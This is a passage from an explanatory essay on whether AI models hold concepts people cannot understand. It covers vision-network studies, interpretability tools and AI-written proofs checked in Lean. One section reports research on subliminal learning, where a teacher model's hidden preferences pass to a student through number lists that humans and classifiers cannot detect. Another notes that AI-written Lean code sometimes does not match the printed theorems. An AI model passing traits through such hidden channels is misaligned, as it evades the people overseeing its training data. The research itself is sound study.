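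Later work qualified both halves of the claim. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that the patterns were much less useful to networks trained without labels, so they may partly reflect training with labels. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of altered pictures and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the picture altered towards "cat" somewhat more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than two levels, so the patterns are not completely invisible. In any case, the experiment is evidence about perception rather than concepts, because the classes were ordinary human ones and the idea of a faint pattern spread over many pixels is easy to understand.

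Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) examined the opposite problem in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In the study of colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look the same. To make a metamer for a network, the researchers started with noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations, at a chosen layer, as a natural image or sound. From that layer on, the network responds to the two in nearly the same way. People often could not recognise metamers matched at late layers at all.

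Metamers show which differences between inputs a network ignores. A network that treats a dog and a patch of coloured static alike has missed a distinction that people make, but that doesn't mean it has a concept they lack. Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too, and those they could recognise tended to be the ones that people could. Much of the difference from human perception therefore seems specific to each network, which is evidence against a way of seeing that machines share. It would be mechanistic chauvinism to conclude that these networks can't recognise dogs, but explaining a network's response by saying that it "sees a dog" leads to bad predictions about how it will respond to static.

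In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical scans, which clinical experts often cannot do. Given one patient from a racial group and one from outside it, the networks scored the first as more likely to belong to the group 91 to 99 per cent of the time on X-rays and 81 per cent on mammograms. Guessing would be right half the time. On the same measure, predictions from body-mass index alone scored 55 per cent and predictions from the distribution of diseases 61 per cent, so neither explained the result. The networks still did well after filters removed so much from the images that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

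Lotter (2024) found that the way hospitals took and processed chest X-rays influenced the networks' predictions of race, so part of the signal may have an ordinary source. A hospital administrator would understand that cue, although a radiologist reading one scan might never notice it. Nobody has fully explained the rest of the signal. But race is a social category that people invented, so the networks were predicting a human concept from cues that people miss. An explanation limited to what radiologists can see would have overlooked a possible source of unequal treatment, which researchers discovered without learning any new concept.

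### Preferences that pass through numbers

Language models can pick up signals in text that looks meaningless to human readers. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) called this *Subliminal Learning*, and *Nature* published their study in 2026. In their main experiment, the researchers tell one copy of a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. A second copy, the student, trains on the remaining lists and then names the teacher's animal as its favourite far more often than before.

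van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and extended it to politicians. A student trained on ordinary numbers mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06 per cent of its answers, and a student whose teacher favoured him did so in about 78 per cent. Another model, Ministral-8B, showed almost no effect. Abilities can pass in a similar way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. A student built from a different model gained nothing, with 9.5 per cent accuracy against 9.3 per cent for its control.

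People cannot see the preference in the numbers, and simple programs can barely detect it. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the sequences of a teacher model that prefers pandas from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5. That difference is too small to judge a single sequence by, but a model might still be able to learn from it across 10,000 sequences.

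In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often each number came first in the teacher's replies, then built new lists by drawing every number independently at those frequencies. This removed any code in the order of the numbers. The new lists still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in versions of a small model called Pythia, and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. For Pythia, then, much of the effect came from some numbers appearing more often than usual, a pattern anyone can understand from a table of frequencies.

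It is stranger that a shift in number frequencies should make a model like elephants. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced the link to one direction in the model's activations. They measured the average difference that the instruction makes,

*v* = average activations with "You love cats" − average activations with a neutral instruction,

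and found that training gave the student a similar shift. Removing *v* from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect. Putting the student's activations along its learned direction back to their original values removed more than half. Adding that direction to a model that had never trained on the numbers produced the preference.

The data are therefore unreadable, but researchers can explain much of the process in a paragraph. The case resembles that of "lack", the word that made Gemma's answers shorter. The preference for cats is a familiar concept, and only its association with certain numbers is foreign to people. Blank and colleagues suggest that the association usually fails to transfer to other models because different models represent concepts in different directions.

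Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. LoRA is a cheap form of training that leaves a model's weights alone and adds a small set of adjustable ones. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and that it depended heavily on context. One student, trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction, named wolves 50.4 per cent of the time when the test began with the same instruction but 12.9 per cent when it began with none, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. Tang and colleagues did get the effect by training all of Pythia's weights. They also found it between models that differed in their starting weights, training data or design, though it was usually much weaker. They counted a run as a success if the student's preference exceeded that of every control student:

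| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median increase in successful runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

These results fit better with incidental associations that are mostly specific to one model than with a rich private language shared between models. If models shared such a language, the effect should transfer easily between them.

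### Evidence that models converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect familiar concepts in models. It proposes that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. One argument is that few representations are good for many tasks, so networks that must do them all will end up with similar ones.

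The main measure asks whether two networks agree about which things are alike. Take *n* pictures with captions. For each pair *i*, find the *k* pictures that a vision network represents as most similar to the picture, and the *k* captions that a language model represents as most similar to the caption. Write *A*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ for these two sets of neighbours. The score is the average overlap,

(1/*n*) Σ |*A*ᵢ ∩ *B*ᵢ| / *k*.

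If a dog's three nearest pictures show a wolf, a fox and a cat, and its caption's three nearest captions describe a wolf, a cat and a lead, the overlap is two out of three. Better language models tended to agree more with vision networks, but the highest score was about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. With about a thousand pairs, chance would give 0.1 shared neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong alignment hidden by noise or weak alignment with large differences still to explain.

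Critics have since questioned the measurements. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because of their size. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence on measures of overall structure disappeared, although networks still agreed about which items were neighbours. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that agreement about neighbours fell considerably when they used millions of examples instead of about a thousand. This suggests that the networks share broad categories more than fine distinctions, since any other dog may count as a near neighbour in a small collection, while in a huge one the nearest picture has to match in breed, pose and setting.

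Even perfect agreement between networks would not show whether people share their concepts, since networks could agree on a concept that no person has. Comparing models with people tests this more directly. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave models sets of three objects and asked which was the odd one out. From 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects, they calculated 66 dimensions that accounted for the choices. People could interpret many of these dimensions, and the objects grouped much as they do in people's judgements.

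Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) urge more caution in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*. They applied the same kind of analysis to an image classifier, and its dimensions also looked interpretable. On closer comparison, the classifier relied much more on visual properties, while people relied more on meaning. A dimension can therefore have a sensible label without matching the concept the label suggests. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people's and language models' ratings of several thousand words. The models' ratings were closest to people's for properties unrelated to the senses or the body, and furthest from them for properties related to movement.

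All three studies began with objects or words that people already know, so they could not have discovered a concept without a human name. Convergence may also be most likely for everyday objects. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on more capable future systems, points out that physics has changed its basic concepts several times since the ancient Greeks, while the concept of a dog has hardly changed. The features people already use to recognise dogs may be as good as any. A system that answers hard scientific questions could benefit from new mathematics, and one that works in an unfamiliar field may need concepts that people never had a reason to invent.

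The essay also notes a pressure against forming new concepts, which can take a lot of effort to develop and use. Aiming a cannon, for example, doesn't require quantum mechanics. The essay predicts that this effort will matter less as systems improve. The argument is plausible, but it implies only that models will develop concepts that are new to people, as quantum mechanics once was. It gives no independent reason to think that people couldn't learn them.

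### What a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a different kind of evidence in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for the parts of a model's activity that it could report in words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would change the model's tendency to produce each token at that point in the text or later, averaged over a thousand texts. They call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the Jacobian matrix, a table of such rates of change. Applied to the activations at one point in a text, it produces a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say, whether or not it says them.

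When the model read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider vector for the ant vector, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, random swaps gave the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Much of the model's multi-step reasoning therefore passes through quantities with ordinary English names.

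About 25 of these quantities were active at a time, and they never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. A median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the model's full representation of a familiar concept lay in the part that the lens could read. Yet exchanging that part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, while exchanging the rest did so in only 5 per cent.

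Most of the sparse autoencoder features outside the readable part concerned grammar and bookkeeping, so it would be wrong to call 90 per cent of a model alien. In one experiment, Claude continued a passage and broke its lines at about the right width, which requires keeping track of their length. No numbers appeared in the lens, and changing the numbers there did not affect the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and Claude answered "46". Changing the forties to sixties then changed its answer to "65". The model could therefore use an ordinary concept, a character count, without putting it in a form it could report.

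The study can't rule out machine-only concepts either. The lens lists tokens from the model's vocabulary, so it cannot show a concept that has no word, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it also misses many concepts that take several tokens to write. In some layers, certain autoencoder features seemed to play the same role as the readable quantities, and to do so more strongly than the lens's own vectors. The researchers take this as a sign that the lens captures only part of what the model reasons with. The rest may include phrases and concepts that have no name.

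### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

None of this evidence identifies an alien concept. The grandmaster study tested only whether people can learn something new from a machine, so whether some concepts are impossible for people to learn is still mostly a theoretical question.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which has a strong and a weak form. The strong form holds that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, provided that the intelligence belongs to a suitable "explanatory complexity class". The weak form makes the same claim about most of its important behaviour. They present both as conjectures for others to make precise and then prove or refute, and offer no argument that either is true. If the weak form is false, they say, researchers should consider moving away from mechanistic interpretability.

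They explain the principle with an analogy to computers, taken from David Deutsch. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that could imitate any other computing machine if it had the right instructions. That is why a cheap laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory. If explanation works similarly, any intelligence above a certain threshold can understand anything that any other such intelligence can. People would be above that threshold, so they could understand any idea a superhuman model had, although the model would differ from them in speed and memory.

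The usual reply is that other animals have firm limits. In Noam Chomsky's example, a rat can learn many mazes but not one that requires it to turn at every prime-numbered junction, and some ideas may be beyond people in the same way. Deutsch's side can answer that people, unlike rats, have languages in which they can describe any computation and build new concepts from old ones. The two sides disagree about whether language removed the kind of limit that rats have or only moved it further away.

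A person can carry out a computation without understanding it. Someone who worked through a language model's arithmetic by hand would eventually know the next token but not why the model produced it. Turing's result on universal computation implies that people could imitate a model in principle, but Explanatory Optimism also requires that there be an explanation people can understand.

Such an account could exist and still be too long to use. If the shortest faithful explanation of a model contained ten billion words, one person reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need over 300 years to finish it. A thousand people could divide it up and finish in four months, but like de Prony's human computers, none of them would understand the whole. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow people unlimited time, concise explanations and tools to help them remember, so a very long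 explanation would not refute their strong form, even though an engineer who has to decide this month whether to release a model could not use it.

An explanation can be long without containing any concept that people lack. A model that has memorised a million birthdays cannot be described briefly, because no rule generates them, but each entry is easy to understand. An alien concept would be one that people could not understand even on its own and with the best possible teaching. Engineers could deal with the birthdays by looking up the entries they need, but that would not help with an alien concept.

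The principle is also incomplete, because nobody has defined an explanatory complexity class. If the term means the class of minds that people can understand, the principle is true by definition and therefore uninformative. If the class includes every system that a company might train, the principle is a bold claim with very little evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the definitions of the class and of "most" to future work.

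### Measuring the weak form

Researchers could test the weak form without waiting for a full theory if they chose a way to measure "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest using the share of variation that people can explain. Anthropic's results show a problem with applying this to activations, because the 6 or 7 per cent that researchers could read with the lens affected what Claude reported far more than the rest did. The measure should therefore weight each part of a model by its effect on behaviour.

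One test would start with randomly chosen parts of a model, so that researchers couldn't pick the easy ones. A team would write an explanation of each part. The researchers would then replace the part's activations with the values that the explanation predicts, and calculate

share explained = (error with the part removed − error with the explanation in its place) / (error with the part removed − error of the original model).

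If removing a part raises the error from 3.0 to 5.0, and replacing the part with the explanation brings the error down to 3.4, the explanation accounts for 80 per cent of the part's effect. Next, people outside the team would study the explanation and predict what the model will do after changes they have not seen, such as swapping spider for ant. A part would count as understood only if the explanation scored well and its readers predicted well, so an explanation that only a program can use would not count in favour of the principle.

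A measure of how much of a model's performance people can explain depends on the choice of tasks as much as on the formula. A small, well-understood model can predict much ordinary text, so people might explain 90 per cent of a large model's performance and still miss everything that makes it better than people. Researchers should therefore include tasks on which the model beats experts, and measure how much of its advantage people can explain.

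The weak form would gain support if people could explain more than half of this advantage and could still do so as models improved. Present methods are far from achieving this. ARC's researchers have struggled to understand even tiny networks, but their difficulty is poor evidence against the principle because they had only the methods available at the time.

Stronger evidence against it would be a lasting difference in how well people and programs can use an explanation. Suppose a program could use an explanation to predict a model's behaviour accurately in new situations, but people with the same explanation stopped improving at a low level, even with years of teaching, new vocabulary and help from AI tutors. The program's success would show that the explanation contained real knowledge, and the people's failure would suggest that they couldn't acquire it. If the program also failed, the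 explanation might be wrong.

Even then, the result would be provisional. However many students fail to learn a concept, one may later succeed with a better teacher or notation, which would show that people can learn it.

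## How mathematics treats proofs that no one can survey

Some proofs are already too long for anyone to read, even if people can learn any concept. Mathematicians have argued about such proofs for fifty years, and many now distinguish knowing that a theorem is true from understanding why. The blog post *Even more on AI and math* observes that mathematicians seldom had one without the other before computers, because the best way to make sure a statement was true was to see why.

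### The four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie asked whether four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries with a common border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that they are, using about 1,200 hours of computer time.

If some map needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map. Appel and Haken drew up a list of configurations, which are small arrangements of neighbouring countries, and showed that every map contains at least one of them. They also showed that the smallest map needing five colours could not contain any of them, so no map needs five colours.

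A simpler list shows how this works. It is enough to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at every corner. If country *i* has *n*ᵢ neighbours, a formula of Euler's implies that

Σ (6 − *n*ᵢ) = 12.

The total is positive, so at least one country must have fewer than six neighbours. If it has three, merging it with one of them gives a map smaller than the smallest exception, so four colours are enough for it. When the country goes back in, its three neighbours use at most three colours and leave one free. The smallest exception therefore contains no country with three neighbours. Alfred Kempe published a similar argument for four and five neighbours in 1879, but in 1890 Percy Heawood found a mistake in the case of five.

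Appel and Haken replaced the troublesome five-neighbour country with more than 1,800 larger configurations. They showed that every map contains at least one of these, doing much of that work by hand. For each configuration, a computer went through the possible colourings of the surrounding ring of countries and checked, roughly, that each one either extended to the countries inside or could be changed into one that did. The largest rings had 14 countries, which can be coloured with four colours in 199,291 ways, even when colourings that differ only by swapping colours are counted as one. Nobody could check that many cases by hand for hundreds of configurations.

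The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that anyone who accepted the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem had changed the concept of proof. He thought a traditional proof was convincing, formalizable and surveyable, meaning that a person could go through all of it. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part, so belief in the theorem depended partly on an experiment with a machine. He imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius called Simon. Simon first gives them proofs they can follow, but later he only announces results, and they accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko granted that there is evidence that computers are reliable, but this evidence comes from engineering and physics, not mathematics.

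Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying is a way to check whether an argument is a proof, not part of what makes it a proof, so computers had only given mathematicians another way to check. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in the same year that mathematicians already relied on empirical assumptions when they trusted a long calculation, since people can also make mistakes when calculating by hand.

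These replies seem right about the concept of proof. But in 1976 a sceptic still had to trust a program written for this one job, or write another. Neil Robertson and three colleagues wrote another in the 1990s and cut the list to 633 configurations. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a version of the whole proof in Coq, a general-purpose program that checks each logical step. Sceptics then had to trust only Coq and the computer running it. Gonthier's version dealt with the doubts about the proof's correctness, but it didn't make the proof easier to survey or more illuminating.

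### Oranges and Pythagorean triples

Johannes Kepler suggested in 1611 that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74 per cent. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. The proof reduced the problem to several thousand possible arrangements around a sphere, and ruled out the alternatives by solving about 100,000 optimisation problems on a computer. It consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

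The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who reported after four years that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. They had found no fatal error, but they had run out of energy because checking the code line by line, along with the assumptions connecting it to the text, was a larger job than refereeing a paper. The journal still published the proof in 2005.

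Hales was not satisfied with 99 per cent, so in 2003 he started Flyspeck, a project to write out the entire argument, including the calculations, in a form that two proof-checking programs could verify. He expected it to take about twenty years of work. More than twenty people contributed, and they finished in August 2014, after eleven and a half years. Checking one class of inequalities alone took about 5,000 hours of processor time. The blog Computational Complexity (2026), reviewing a history of such projects, describes Hales as wanting to convince the world that he was right. It contrasts him with Peter Scholze, who wanted a program to check a difficult theorem of his own to convince himself.

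A 2016 proof by Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek contains far fewer ideas that a geometer can follow than Hales's proof does. It concerns Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three positive whole numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham had asked whether one could colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible for the numbers up to 7,825.

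They turned the problem into logic. Each number became a true-or-false variable, true for red, and each triple became two rules requiring that at least one of its numbers is red and at least one is not. There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour the numbers, a figure with 2,356 digits. Symmetries and shortcuts reduced the search to around a trillion cases, which a supercomputer worked through in two days. The resulting proof took up 200 terabytes, and a separate program checked it.

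Any colouring of the smaller numbers that follows the rules leaves no colour for 7,825, because 7,825 completes one triple whose other two numbers are both red and another whose other two are both blue. But nobody can explain why this first happens at 7,825, or take an idea from the proof that would help answer the same question for three colours. Mathematicians accept the result because the check was sound, but most would agree that it taught them very little about Pythagorean triples.

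### How a proof assistant works

Coq and the two programs used in Flyspeck are proof assistants. The one most mathematicians now discuss is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving software correct, according to Computational Complexity.

In Lean, a statement is a kind of specification, and a proof is an object that meets it. A proof of "*A* and *B*" is a pair made of a proof of *A* and a proof of *B*. A proof of "if *A* and *B*, then *B* and *A*" is a procedure that turns any such pair into a proof of "*B* and *A*", which it can do by swapping the two parts. Long proofs consist of enormous numbers of such pieces, and Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each piece fits its specification.

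The kernel will reject a proof if a step is wrong, whether a person, a search program or an unreliable language model wrote it. The kernel can have bugs, and Lean's has had some, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in Hindustan Times, explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another.

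The kernel cannot check whether the statement is the one people meant. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers. Somebody might write it in Lean as

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ.

If Fermat's Last Theorem is written in Lean without requiring the numbers to be positive, the statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will still compile the statement, and would accept a one-line proof that it is false. If a company asked its AI model to settle the theorem in this form, the model could return a valid refutation that had nothing to do with what Fermat claimed.

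An expert would spot this mistake at once, but many statements are much longer because they depend on new definitions. The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Buzzard reports that the definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines in a library written by AI, and that he has met nobody who claims to have checked all the important ones. He thinks the best evidence for the statement's correctness is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable, since a careless error often makes a statement false and therefore unprovable, but a successful proof would not reveal an error that made the statement too easy to prove.

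### OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* that they covered 372 families of related results, chosen after the company had posed about 4,000 problems, and that each result took an average of about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro computing power.

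Buzzard estimates that about 45 per cent of the papers have some Lean code, while Techno-Science, in *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, gives a figure of about 42 per cent for the main results. These figures overstate how much Lean has confirmed, because in about 38 of the 290 theorems that Buzzard counts as having code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

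A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error in a proof. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. The advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings, according to the International Business Times article *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Buzzard has no particular reason to think that the remaining Lean code will fail, but in mid-November he wrote that nobody had yet tested it systematically.

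### A Lean proof that differs from the paper

OpenAI had already announced a more famous result in September, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars to anyone who determines whether their solutions can break down. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and produced a 166-page argument that a fluid starting at rest can reach infinite speed in a finite time if an outside force pushes it, which Clay's rules allow. A second model then wrote a version of the argument in Lean.

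*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) found no announcement by 20 September that any outsider had compiled the code, inspected its axioms and checked that its statements matched Clay's. Two days later, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the code did compile and that mathematicians seemed to agree the result was correct (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

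In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the code with the paper and reported in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the two do not correspond. Many results in the Lean version, such as Lemma 8.6, assume tighter limits on how fast certain functions change than the matching results in the paper do. The extra assumptions make these results weaker, so they do not support the printed versions. Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times in *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

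This is the problem of faithfulness in a new setting. A mathematician who works through the 166 pages may learn a lot, but not necessarily about the argument that Lean checked, just as a person can read a language model's written reasoning and learn little about how the model reached its answer. But mathematicians have an advantage because they can compare the pages with the checked argument line by line in a common language.

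Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University have since claimed a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down without any outside force. Outsiders could not fully check their 79-page paper of 20 November when it appeared, because a key step needs numerical data that the pair had not yet released, as Hindustan Times explains in *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

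OpenAI handled a third result differently. In October it claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists examined the statement and confirmed that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem, but they relied on Lean to check the steps. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint in *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

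### The Riemann hypothesis in a day

On the day of the second Navier–Stokes claim, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. The next day, the organisations responsible for Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the statement and the proof.

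They could act quickly because Buzzard had published four questions to ask of any AI-written Lean proof eight days earlier. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), describes how the proof met each of them:

| Question | How people checked |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the intended one? | Alpöge had proved a version already in Mathlib, which experts had reviewed |
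| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it, using about 100 gigabytes of memory |
| Does it contain an altered definition or an extra axiom? | Two tools compared the theorem with a fresh copy of the statement that depended only on Mathlib |
| Could a bug in Lean have let an error through? | Independently written kernels checked the complete proof, a file of 61.6 gigabytes |

One of the independent kernels took less than 28 minutes and another took just over three minutes. Flyspeck took more than eleven years mostly because people had to write the formal proof, whereas Alpöge's was already in Lean. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo later repeated the checks and found no errors, as Techno-Science reports in *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

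The first question was unusually easy to answer. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described the formal statement before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit one. The certificate also supports one of OpenAI's claims from October, when its model argued that the zeta function has no zeros where the real part of its input is greater than 7/8. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2, so OpenAI's conclusion follows whether or not its own proof is correct.

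According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto considers the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but says no human understands it yet. That includes Alpöge, who admits he doesn't yet follow all the arguments.

Some mathematicians are uneasy about trusting Lean at all. Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and won't claim to know a result until he has studied it. Tymoczko had a similar worry about Simon. Asaf Karagila goes further. In his post *Why I don't trust Lean code from AI* (2026), he says he has not read the Lean proof of an OpenAI result he criticised and does not intend to.

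But a sceptic can check Lean's result by writing a new kernel and running the whole proof through it, whereas the Martians could only note that Simon had been right before. Computational reliabilists would call this check good evidence of reliability. Friedman is still right that most people will never run it, and that doing so would not give them any insight into the theorem.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

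William Thurston's essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) is the classic statement of what such proofs lack. Thurston, a geometer who had won the Fields Medal, preferred to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, because he thought it misleading to ask how they prove theorems. He believed that the controversy over the four-colour theorem reflected people's desire to understand the proof as well as to know the result, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem's truth.

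He had learned this from his own career. As a young man he proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. The proofs were correct, but other mathematicians found the papers hard to absorb. Within a few years most had left the subject, partly because they thought he was leaving them little to prove. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining his way of thinking, and a community formed that could continue the work without him.

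Mathematicians made similar complaints about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from it, and that the problem had never been only about the answer. Gómez-Serrano objected that the paper doesn't distinguish important steps from routine ones. Buckmaster hopes that insight into the equations would provide tools for studying turbulence and the lift on aircraft wings, but knowing only that solutions can break down doesn't provide those tools. Terence Tao had already said in March that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

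Knowing that a theorem is true has its own value, however. Many published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a correct proof of it would establish them all, even if nobody could read the proof. Mathematicians looking for a counterexample could stop. Engineers who use a theorem to guarantee that a code is secure need the theorem to be true, but they don't need to know why it is.

Mathematicians can also come to understand a proof after it appears. OpenAI's October release included a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, numbers that would have disturbed the pattern of the primes, do not exist. Within weeks mathematicians were competing to simplify it. Ben Green of Oxford found an elegant version by talking to OpenAI's Astra model, and Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, shortened the proof to three pages, as Quanta Magazine describes in *Transformation*. Bryce Kerr, who assembled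 another version, seldom reads AI-written papers directly. He asks a model for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and returns with questions when he gets stuck.

This closely resembles the agentic interpretability that Kim and colleagues propose. It works here because if the model gives Kerr a bad explanation, the details will not work out when he tries to complete the proof. Other settings may lack such a check. A person who asks a model why it refused a loan, for example, has no comparable way to find a mistake. The Landau–Siegel case is also not typical of every long proof. Mathematicians have been simplifying the four-colour proof for fifty years, and it still needs a computer.

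### What carries over to interpretability

Mathematicians no longer require that people understand every step of a proof, but they do require that people understand the statement, since a certificate is useless to anyone who doesn't know what it certifies. They also still want understanding for its own sake. The Clay Mathematics Institute will not award its prize for a solution until the work has been in print for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it, even if a proof assistant's kernel verifies it sooner.

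Interpretability researchers could adopt the same division. People would have to understand the claim about a model, while a program could check evidence too long or too strange for anyone to read. Compact proofs already work like this, since anyone can understand a guarantee about a model's accuracy without reading the calculation behind it.

Few of the claims people care about are so exact. Suppose a company wants to prove that its model is safe, and defines this to mean that the model never produces any text on a list of 10,000 dangerous instructions. The proof could be perfect and the model could still give the same instructions in other words, or in Portuguese. Like the refutation of Fermat, this is a correct proof of the wrong statement. Mathematicians can repair the Fermat statement by excluding zero, but nobody knows how to write down everything that "safe" should exclude. This incompleteness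 is why Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted people to read explanations.

A claim that a model uses a certain concept has the same weakness. Researchers might define "uses the concept of a dog" to mean that deleting a particular direction in the activations lowers the model's accuracy on 5,000 labelled photographs of dogs by at least 20 percentage points. This definition is exact, and anyone with the model can test it. But the answer might change with drawings or a 10-point threshold, so two teams could each test their own definition correctly and still disagree about whether the model uses the concept. There is no library of expert-approved definitions to settle which one is right.

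The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is easy to certify because it was fixed before anyone had a proof. Interpretability researchers can at least do the same, and publish the exact claim and its definitions before they look for an explanation that satisfies them. At present the same people often choose the feature, the test and the threshold together, so they can easily settle on a claim that the evidence happens to support. Fixing the claim first would not show that it captures what people mean by "dog" or "safe". Researchers would still have to judge that themselves, and unlike a theorem, their judgement would need revising when the model was given cases they had not thought of.

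## How games, engineering and the natural sciences treat machine results they cannot explain

### Chess endgames

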